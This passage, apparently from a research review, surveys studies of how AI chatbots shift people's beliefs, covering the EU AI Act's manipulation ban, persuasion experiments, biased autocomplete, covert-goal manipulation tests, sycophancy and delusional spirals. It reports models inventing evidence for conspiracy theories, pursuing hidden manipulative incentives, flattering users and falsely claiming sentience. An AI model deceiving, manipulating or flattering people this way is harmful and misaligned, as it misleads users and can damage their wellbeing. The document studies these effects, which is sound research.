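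One might object that beliefs formed in this way are still less rational than they could have been, but McKenna replies that this depends on the alternative. Most people can't work out most issues alone. Talking to a very well-informed friend about the fall of the Gaddafi regime in Libya would be better than reading a language model's summary, but talking to an ill-informed friend would be worse.

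McKenna is less sure about an argument based on John Stuart Mill's claim that someone who knows only his own side of a case knows little even about that side. The argument is that if everyone relied on AI summaries, eventually nobody might understand an issue well enough to explain the reasons on each side. McKenna takes this seriously but thinks it looks alarmist unless someone can explain, step by step, why people would stop examining arguments for themselves.

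He worries mainly about who supplies the arguments. He compares AI systems to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who are popularly thought to have argued for any conclusion if paid. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and people depend on others to give them a fair sample. AI can produce enormous numbers of arguments, and only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems.

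Suppose there are ten arguments for a policy and ten against it, all equally good, and the AI systems most people use mention eight of the arguments for it and two of those against. Someone who correctly weighs every argument she hears will probably support the policy. Nothing has bypassed her reasoning, and every claim she relied on may be true. Her position is like Bob's, except that the omissions may not have been deliberate.

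Rules for the ethical use of persuasive AI may not solve this. If a rule allowed systems to argue only for true conclusions, people who doubted the safety of a new vaccine would object to using AI in a vaccination campaign, because they would deny that the conclusion was true. McKenna also doubts that AI will become much more persuasive than people, because humans have evolved to be wary of sources that may not have their interests at heart. This prediction about human psychology needs testing.

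Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, uses the term epistemic agency for people's control over their own beliefs. His example is Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior, has learned that there is no scientific evidence for this, and wants to give the belief up. AI could make this harder. A political group could use it to target her with racist propaganda. Her social media feed could leave out people who disagree. Or she could keep seeing statistics that link skin colour with success in her society, and take them as support for her belief even though they don't show that one causes the other. Of these, only the propaganda requires someone to intend to influence her.

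Claire remains free to change her mind, but keeping the old belief takes less effort. Coeckelbergh compares this to a supermarket that displays organic products prominently, which affects what people buy without removing any of their options. His concern adds to the check for correction, because a belief may survive a correction when Claire's surroundings keep supplying new support for it, even if no single message she reads would count as manipulation.

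Coeckelbergh writes mainly about machine learning in social media, and he gives reasons to expect these effects but does not measure them. AI could also make it easier for Claire to revise her belief. She could ask a chatbot why skin colour and success are correlated and get an explanation of the effects of discrimination within seconds. So AI could strengthen or weaken her control over her beliefs, depending on what the systems she uses show her and what she asks them.

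### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation. According to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), point (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if:

- the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
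- it causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken; and
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

Point (b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but the technique doesn't have to be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive.

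These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. Amendments adopted in July 2026 left both points unchanged but added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

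The European Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, interpret "purposefully" to include manipulation that no designer or user intended. As the law firm Stevens & Bolton explains, they treat the AI system itself as capable of using manipulative techniques. The guidelines would therefore cover the algorithm that discovered the guilt-inducing message, if the harm were serious enough. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also expect the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before releasing it.

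The harm threshold makes the ban much narrower than the philosophical accounts. According to another law firm, Freshfields, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. A traveller who takes the 9:15 out of misplaced guilt and loses an hour's sleep has not suffered significant harm. Under several of the accounts, the assistant would still have manipulated her. None of them requires harm, and few if any philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person. For example, Irving's manipulation of Tonya benefits her, but many people would still see something wrong with it.

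Article 5 also protects decisions rather than beliefs. If a chatbot flattered someone into a false belief about history, and the belief never affected what she did, the ban wouldn't apply. Other laws, including EU rules on consumer protection and personal data, might still cover a practice that Article 5 allows.

Researchers can study techniques that the Act bans in products. The Commission's guidelines say that experiments on how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI are outside the Act if the system exists solely for scientific research. Companies may also try out such techniques while developing a product, but this exemption ends when they put the system on the market or test it in real-world conditions.

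## Belief change through facts and arguments in conversation

When the travel assistant shows a traveller the railway's notice, it gives her a reason to change her mind. On one view, chatbots persuade people mainly in this way, by telling them relevant things they didn't know, and emotional appeals or messages fitted to someone's personality add little. If so, a chatbot should become more persuasive when it offers more evidence and lose most of its influence when it offers none. Recent experiments largely confirm that evidence matters. They give much less support to the hope that, because true conclusions usually have more good evidence behind them, chatbots would argue for them more successfully than for false ones.

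### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one of 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

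A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or 3 to 4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
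| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (Llama models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

For the third of these changes, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference. Overall, further training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting increased it by up to 27%. No method of personalisation added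 more than a point.

The prompts covered eight strategies. The one that asked for facts and evidence produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques did worse than the bare instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

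To find out why, the researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were usually more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion. But the researchers didn't assign models a particular number of claims, so a prompt that asks for more facts may also have improved the arguments in other ways.

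The more persuasive versions were often less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims, and 81% counted as accurate. When they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell to 62%, from 78% under other prompts. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

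This trade-off doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model pushed to make many factual claims may run out of accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts, though its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

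Later experiments bear on McKenna's doubt that AI will become much more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points in text conversations, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

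The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching. So McKenna's prediction fails for ordinary text chat, but the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write rather than better rhetoric.

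Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Taking the facts away

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same holds for elections. In three experiments, models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. Conversations of three to five rounds changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

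According to Nature Asia (2025), facts and evidence about policy persuaded voters more than discussion of the candidates' personal qualities. In Canada and Poland, the models became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using factual claims. But in all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

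Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes of persuasion one at a time. Their participants believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landing was a hoax, and explained why. GPT-4 then argued against it. In the standard version, belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. The other versions changed what the model did or what participants knew about it:

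| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told not to use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. Without facts, the model told stories and appealed to people's feelings. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked participants to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. But the instruction also removed sources and reasoning, so the experiment can't show which removal made this version weaker.

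The short replies are the best evidence that the number of claims isn't all that matters. They contained half as many words as the standard replies and about a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2). If each claim added 0.3 points to the effect, as in the British political experiments, 8.5 fewer claims should have weakened it by about 2.5 points. Instead the effect was slightly larger, and the statistical uncertainty allows for a reduction of at most about 1.5 points. This may be because a few well-chosen facts are enough to undermine a conspiracy theory, while a political opinion depends on weighing many considerations.

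A second experiment replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the participant's own reasons. Belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on rapport or on wearing people down over several rounds. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic one.

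The view that chatbots persuade by giving reasons faces a harder test in the days after a shocking event, when facts are scarce. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Google's Gemini talked to people who suspected a conspiracy. Their belief in the conspiracy fell by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, relative to people who discussed an unrelated topic.

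A list of 15 verified facts about the assassination attempt on Trump lowered belief in conspiracy theories about it by only about a point, so people needed more than access to the facts. In conversation, the model could apply the facts to a person's own suspicions. It could also point out that missing information isn't evidence of a cover-up, which is a good reason to doubt a conspiracy theory even when little is known. The model relied less on evidence than it does with older conspiracy theories, and more often advised caution, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. The researchers didn't vary these strategies, so we don't know which of them worked.

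Some people may also have learned to be more careful in general. When a second gunman threatened Trump two months later, people who had talked to the model about the first attempt were less likely to think that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on people's beliefs about a later shooting at a church.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

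In these experiments the model argued against theories that were mostly false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for them too. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part, so that their belief could rise or fall. The researchers then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. An automated check later classified 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false.

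The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version but required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards. The instructions in every study except the third allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
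|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two studies, the model moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. People in the first study rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative, perhaps because they had heard less of that side before. But large changes were more common towards the truth. The model changed belief by at least 40 points in 16% of people when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

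A fifth model, GPT-5.2, was told to argue for the theory but usually argued against it, which lowered belief by 14 points. Whether a chatbot favours the truth therefore depends heavily on how its developers train it, and much less on its users' ability to spot falsehoods.

Requiring GPT-4o to be truthful worked partly for the same reason. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it made no real attempt to, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Neither a rule against false claims nor checking each claim separately would stop this.

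After the model had argued for a theory, participants read a notice that it might have lied, and a new instance of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below where it started. These conditions were close to ideal, since the correction came within minutes and addressed exactly what the person had heard. A voter who hears a false claim from a chatbot at home may never see a correction.

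Participants in the fourth study also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the models argued for a theory, the proportion rose by less than 9 points even with the most effective one, and none of the increases was statistically clear. People may have been reluctant to spread a theory they still doubted. A dispositionalist could add that raising someone's rating of a theory gives them only some of the tendencies that go with believing it.

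### Misled reasoning

Participants responded to what looked like evidence, but they were very bad at telling whether it was true. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

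The conversations may still have changed their beliefs through reasoning. Someone who grows more confident that 9/11 was an inside job because of an invented report can be reasoning well from a false premise, like the traveller who looks for another train because of a lie. Of the four checks, this kind of influence fails the one for dependence on truth but passes the one for correction, at least when the correction is prompt.

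The size of the shifts fits this explanation. By Bayes' rule, hearing a set of claims should change the odds of a theory as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of hearing these claims if the theory is true / probability of hearing them if it is false)

Average belief in the first study was about 55 before the conversation. A rise of 13.6 points takes the odds from 1.2 to 2.2, multiplying them by about 1.8. The model made about 13 substantial factual claims per conversation, so if they counted equally and independently, each would have multiplied the odds by less than 1.05. On that assumption, a person who moved this far was treating each claim as very weak evidence, as a cautious listener might.

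But a model instructed to support the theory will produce 13 claims whether the theory is true or false. Someone who knew this, and couldn't check the claims, should have learned almost nothing from how many there were. Participants knew when they agreed to take part that some information might be inaccurate, but not that the model was allowed to invent evidence. Their reasoning went wrong because they didn't know how the model had selected its claims.

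If people reason about their source, they should be harder to persuade once they have grounds to distrust it, and some evidence suggests that they are. The main finding of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) is that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar effect for models that seem partisan. However, a warning made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*, and Lin and colleagues' participants changed their minds even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. People seem to discount an advocate's claims somewhat, but often by less than they should.

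Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. McKenna makes a similar point.

### Overwhelmed reasoning

The opposing explanation is that the chatbot makes more claims than anyone can assess, so people stop assessing them. They may notice only how many reasons there are and take the number as a sign of a strong case. Their beliefs would then depend on the amount of apparent evidence and hardly at all on its content, which is much closer to bypassing reasoning.

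Several findings from the experiments with debaters fit this explanation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75%. The AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited how much and how fast it wrote. A participant who receives 300 words within a second of sending a message also has little reason to pause over any one sentence. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish this explanation from two others. Each claim might persuade a little on its own, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person.

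Other results are harder to explain by the quantity of information. Shorter replies reduced belief in conspiracy theories just as well. After the assassination attempt on Trump, the model had few facts to give, but it still changed people's minds. In earlier experiments by the same group, the fall in belief lasted at least two months, whereas changes of mind that involve little thought tend to fade sooner. People who scored higher on a test of willingness to revise their beliefs in light of evidence also changed their beliefs more, as we would expect if they were weighing the arguments. They took the test about 12 days after the conversation, though, so being persuaded might have affected how open-minded they said they were.

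Most of this evidence comes from models arguing against conspiracy theories, while most of the evidence for the effect of quantity comes from political issues, so both explanations may be right in different cases. A person who believes the moon landing was a hoax because the flag seemed to wave can give up that reason after learning that a rod held the flag out. Someone deciding whether to support a tax has no single fact to check, and may well be more impressed by a long list of points.

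### An experiment to separate them

The experiment that slowed the AI down changed the length of its messages, their speed and the number of claims at once. A better test would vary these separately and include claims that should make no difference. A model could argue for a position using 5 relevant claims with one group of people and 25 with another. A third group would receive the 5 relevant claims mixed with 20 true but irrelevant ones, in messages as long as those with 25 relevant claims. Some of the relevant claims would be false, and the researchers would know which.

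Half of each group would receive the claims in rapid, long messages, as in the existing experiments. The other half would see them one at a time, with a search tool and as long as they liked to use it. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change | If reasoning is engaged but misled | If reasoning is overwhelmed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 20 irrelevant facts | Little or no extra persuasion | Nearly as much extra persuasion as adding 20 relevant facts |
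| Giving people time and a way to check | False claims lose much of their effect, and true claims keep theirs | True claims lose much of their effect too, because part of it came from quantity |

The irrelevant facts are the more important part of the test. If a traveller is reasoning well, hearing from the assistant how many carriages the 10:40 train has shouldn't make her more confident that it is cancelled.

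Researchers would also learn more by measuring belief during the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a claim after each message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped, about half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then moved partway back. An early change could come from one good argument or from the first impression of a long list. If it came from an argument, it should appear just after the relevant fact, wherever researchers place that fact in the conversation.

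## Belief change without awareness or through emotional pressure

A person who changes her mind because of a list of facts, even invented ones, is responding to what looks like evidence. Some researchers think AI also changes beliefs in ways that don't depend on assessing evidence, such as steering what people write, frightening them or flattering them. If so, people should often be unable to say what influenced them, and a warning may not protect them. The best evidence for this view comes from experiments on autocomplete.

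### Writing with a biased assistant

Email programs and word processors often suggest how to finish a sentence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether biased suggestions change what the writer thinks, in two experiments with 2,582 participants.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. One group wrote without help. Another used an editor in which GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A third read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who used autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than those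 who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant, now running on GPT-4, added that it should be, because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The attitudes of people who saw suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions supported, while those of people who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. About three-quarters of those who saw suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied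 that the assistant had influenced them.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues think part of the effect comes from people putting the assistant's views into their own writing and then adopting them. Psychologists have several explanations for why writing something might make a person believe it. She may feel uncomfortable if her stated opinion conflicts with her essay, and adjust the opinion to match (cognitive dissonance). She may work out what she thinks by looking at what she wrote (self-perception). Or writing may bring arguments for one side to mind, so that she recalls them more easily when someone asks her opinion (biased scanning). The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

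Whether the assistant bypassed her reasoning depends on which explanation is right. Cognitive dissonance fits the bypass account well, because discomfort about an essay is not evidence about the death penalty. If biased scanning is right, she did weigh reasons, but from a one-sided sample. Researchers could test this by asking some participants to list arguments for the other side before they give their opinion. This should remove most of the shift if biased scanning explains it, but make less difference if people are inferring their opinions from their essays.

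About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, yet their attitudes shifted too. They may have put the suggested points into their own words, or seeing the suggestions may have been enough. However, these participants chose not to accept any suggestions, so they may have differed in other ways from the people who wrote alone. The comparison with the list is also weak in one respect, because a suggestion appears just as the writer is thinking about the point, and she may give it more thought than an item on a list. The researchers measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts.

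### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their position on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. They then talked to Gemini 3 Pro or turned over cards with written arguments, and answered again. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison wasn't between biased and balanced information.

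The model always had a covert goal, such as getting the person to oppose the policy. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent information. Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and maligning other people. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

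More tactics did not consistently produce more belief change:

| Subject | Gemini compared with the cards | Effect of adding the instruction to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed beliefs more often | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed beliefs more often | Strengthened existing beliefs more often, but was no better at reversing them |
| Health | With only a covert goal, it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards | Reversed beliefs more often |

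If a company tested a chatbot before release by counting its guilt trips and scare tactics, the count would be a poor guide to the chatbot's influence. On public policy, the instruction more than tripled the rate of such tactics without clearly changing more minds. Measuring only belief change would miss failed attempts at manipulation, which many philosophers think are wrong anyway, and would treat a good argument and a successful scare tactic alike. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure the tactics and the belief change separately, and call the belief change "persuasive efficacy" because it may include ordinary persuasion.

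Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less belief change, while those in which the model maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings tended to produce more. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't adjust for how many they tested. Perhaps the model appeals to fear when someone is already resisting, in which case those appeals could be associated with less belief change even if they slightly increase it. To find out, researchers would have to add a frightening sentence to some messages at random and leave the rest unchanged.

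The studies also measured actions, such as whether participants signed a petition, donated part of their bonus or invested it. Compared with the cards, Gemini made people more willing to sign a petition and to put money into their chosen investments, but not to pay for a trial of a supplement. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A model that seems harmless in tests on British voters might therefore have more influence over Indian patients.

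### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

A chatbot can have a covert goal even when it is giving everyday advice. In Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues' *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for advice about topics such as loneliness, investing or whether to trust companies with their data. The researchers gave some versions of the model a hidden incentive, which was either harmful, such as making a lonely user depend on the chatbot, or prosocial, such as encouraging that user's independence. Some versions also had a profile of the user. Participants rated a related statement, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests", from 0 to 100 before and after 5 to 10 rounds of conversation.

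Ratings rose by 3.3 points on average, but the median change was close to zero and individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22. The average covers every version of the chatbot, including those with no hidden incentive, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation.

Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to the transcripts. Scores for specific tactics, truthfulness and fairness had almost no relation to how much people's beliefs changed. A general rating of persuasiveness did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14. Language models that read the conversation and predicted the person's final rating did better, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 between predicted and actual changes.

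This agrees with the DeepMind result that manipulative language is a poor predictor of influence. But the main comparison ignored the direction of change, so a participant who moved 20 points away from the chatbot's goal counted the same as one who moved 20 points towards it. Manipulation may have pushed some people towards the goal and annoyed others into moving away from it, and this comparison can't show how many did each.

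Chatbots use persuasive techniques even without a covert goal. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations between users and five models and found an appeal to logic in 68.9% of the models' turns. In conversations about mental health, the models relied much more on emotional support. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of those turns, compared with 19.6% overall, though it is often what a distressed person needs. Because the users were simulated, the study shows how models talk but not whether anyone's beliefs change.

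### Learning a bias from a machine

People can absorb an AI system's bias without hearing any argument for it. In the main experiment of *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

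The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If the faces did not help it predict the answers, and 53% of the answers were "more sad", it would match the most answers by always outputting "more sad". The classifier did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers with a 3% bias.

A new group of people then judged sets of faces, saw the classifier's answer to each and could change their own. Before this, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the interaction, they gave a first answer to each set before seeing the classifier's, and these first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% by the last block. They had learned the bias and were applying it to new faces. The bias didn't grow in this way when people saw other people's answers. It grew, but by less, when the classifier's answers were labelled as a human's.

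People often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them, but learning from it may have been reasonable. Someone who thinks a machine reads faces better than she does should adjust her judgements towards its answers. Glickman and Sharot make this point, and found that an accurate AI improved people's judgements. Their AI was a classifier, not a language model, but *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports a related effect with descriptions of people written by GPT-3.5. The descriptions strengthened or reversed participants' gender stereotypes, depending on their slant.

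### Flattering agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or praise them when they haven't earned it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that it could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and doesn't care about praise, so it doesn't have to work through emotion.

Suppose Ana is trying to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. She thinks it is equally likely to be "even numbers that go up by 2" or "any even numbers". She tells a chatbot that she suspects the first, and it offers another example, 8-10-12. If she assumes that the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the real rule, and that only one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by 2, then the example is ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the first should rise from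 0.5 to 0.91, and a second such example should raise it to 0.99. But if the chatbot chose examples to fit her guess, it would have offered 8-10-12 under either rule, so the example is no evidence for her guess and her confidence should have stayed at 0.5.

In the experiment, 557 people tried to find the rule, which was "any even numbers". They saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1:

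| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To conflict with the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences were the most likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating, which may have distorted that figure, but the gap is very large. The task was a low-stakes puzzle, so it doesn't show how people react when a chatbot agrees with them about something personal.

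In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of their experiments, described in detail in their 2025 paper of the same title, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those with a non-sycophantic one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they trusted their chatbot more and rated its answers more highly.

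This difference could arise because the sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves, the other one made them less sure, or both. To find out, an experiment needs a group that doesn't use AI, which Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before deciding, or decided straight away.

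The chatbots were sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations they raised supported the person's initial leaning. Talking to them still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Telling the chatbots to be more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't leave people further apart than deciding alone did. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected the ordinary chatbots to push people apart.

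A likely reason is that the remaining 38% of considerations were new to people. Someone inclined to send the stranger money has probably already thought of the reasons to do it, and may change her mind when the chatbot mentions a reason not to. In the number puzzle, by contrast, a chatbot that only confirmed people's guesses never gave them evidence against those guesses. A personal quarrel may be more like the puzzle, because the chatbot gets only one person's account. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

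It is also unclear whether users want flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbots less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot as less respectful than an ordinary one, but rated the ordinary one about the same as two sycophantic versions. People may like about as much agreement as chatbots already offer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones and, in two of its studies, also with ones that challenge the user, to separate the effects of agreement and criticism.

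### Delusions in long conversations

Some people have reportedly developed or deepened delusions over months of conversation with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One came to believe that the chatbot was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging it. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

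Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. These statements may have kept people talking, or people who talked for longer may have been more likely to prompt them. The sycophancy figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots tended to agree with and flatter people in all 30 tasks, so frequent agreement can't by itself explain why these 19 people became deluded when most users don't.

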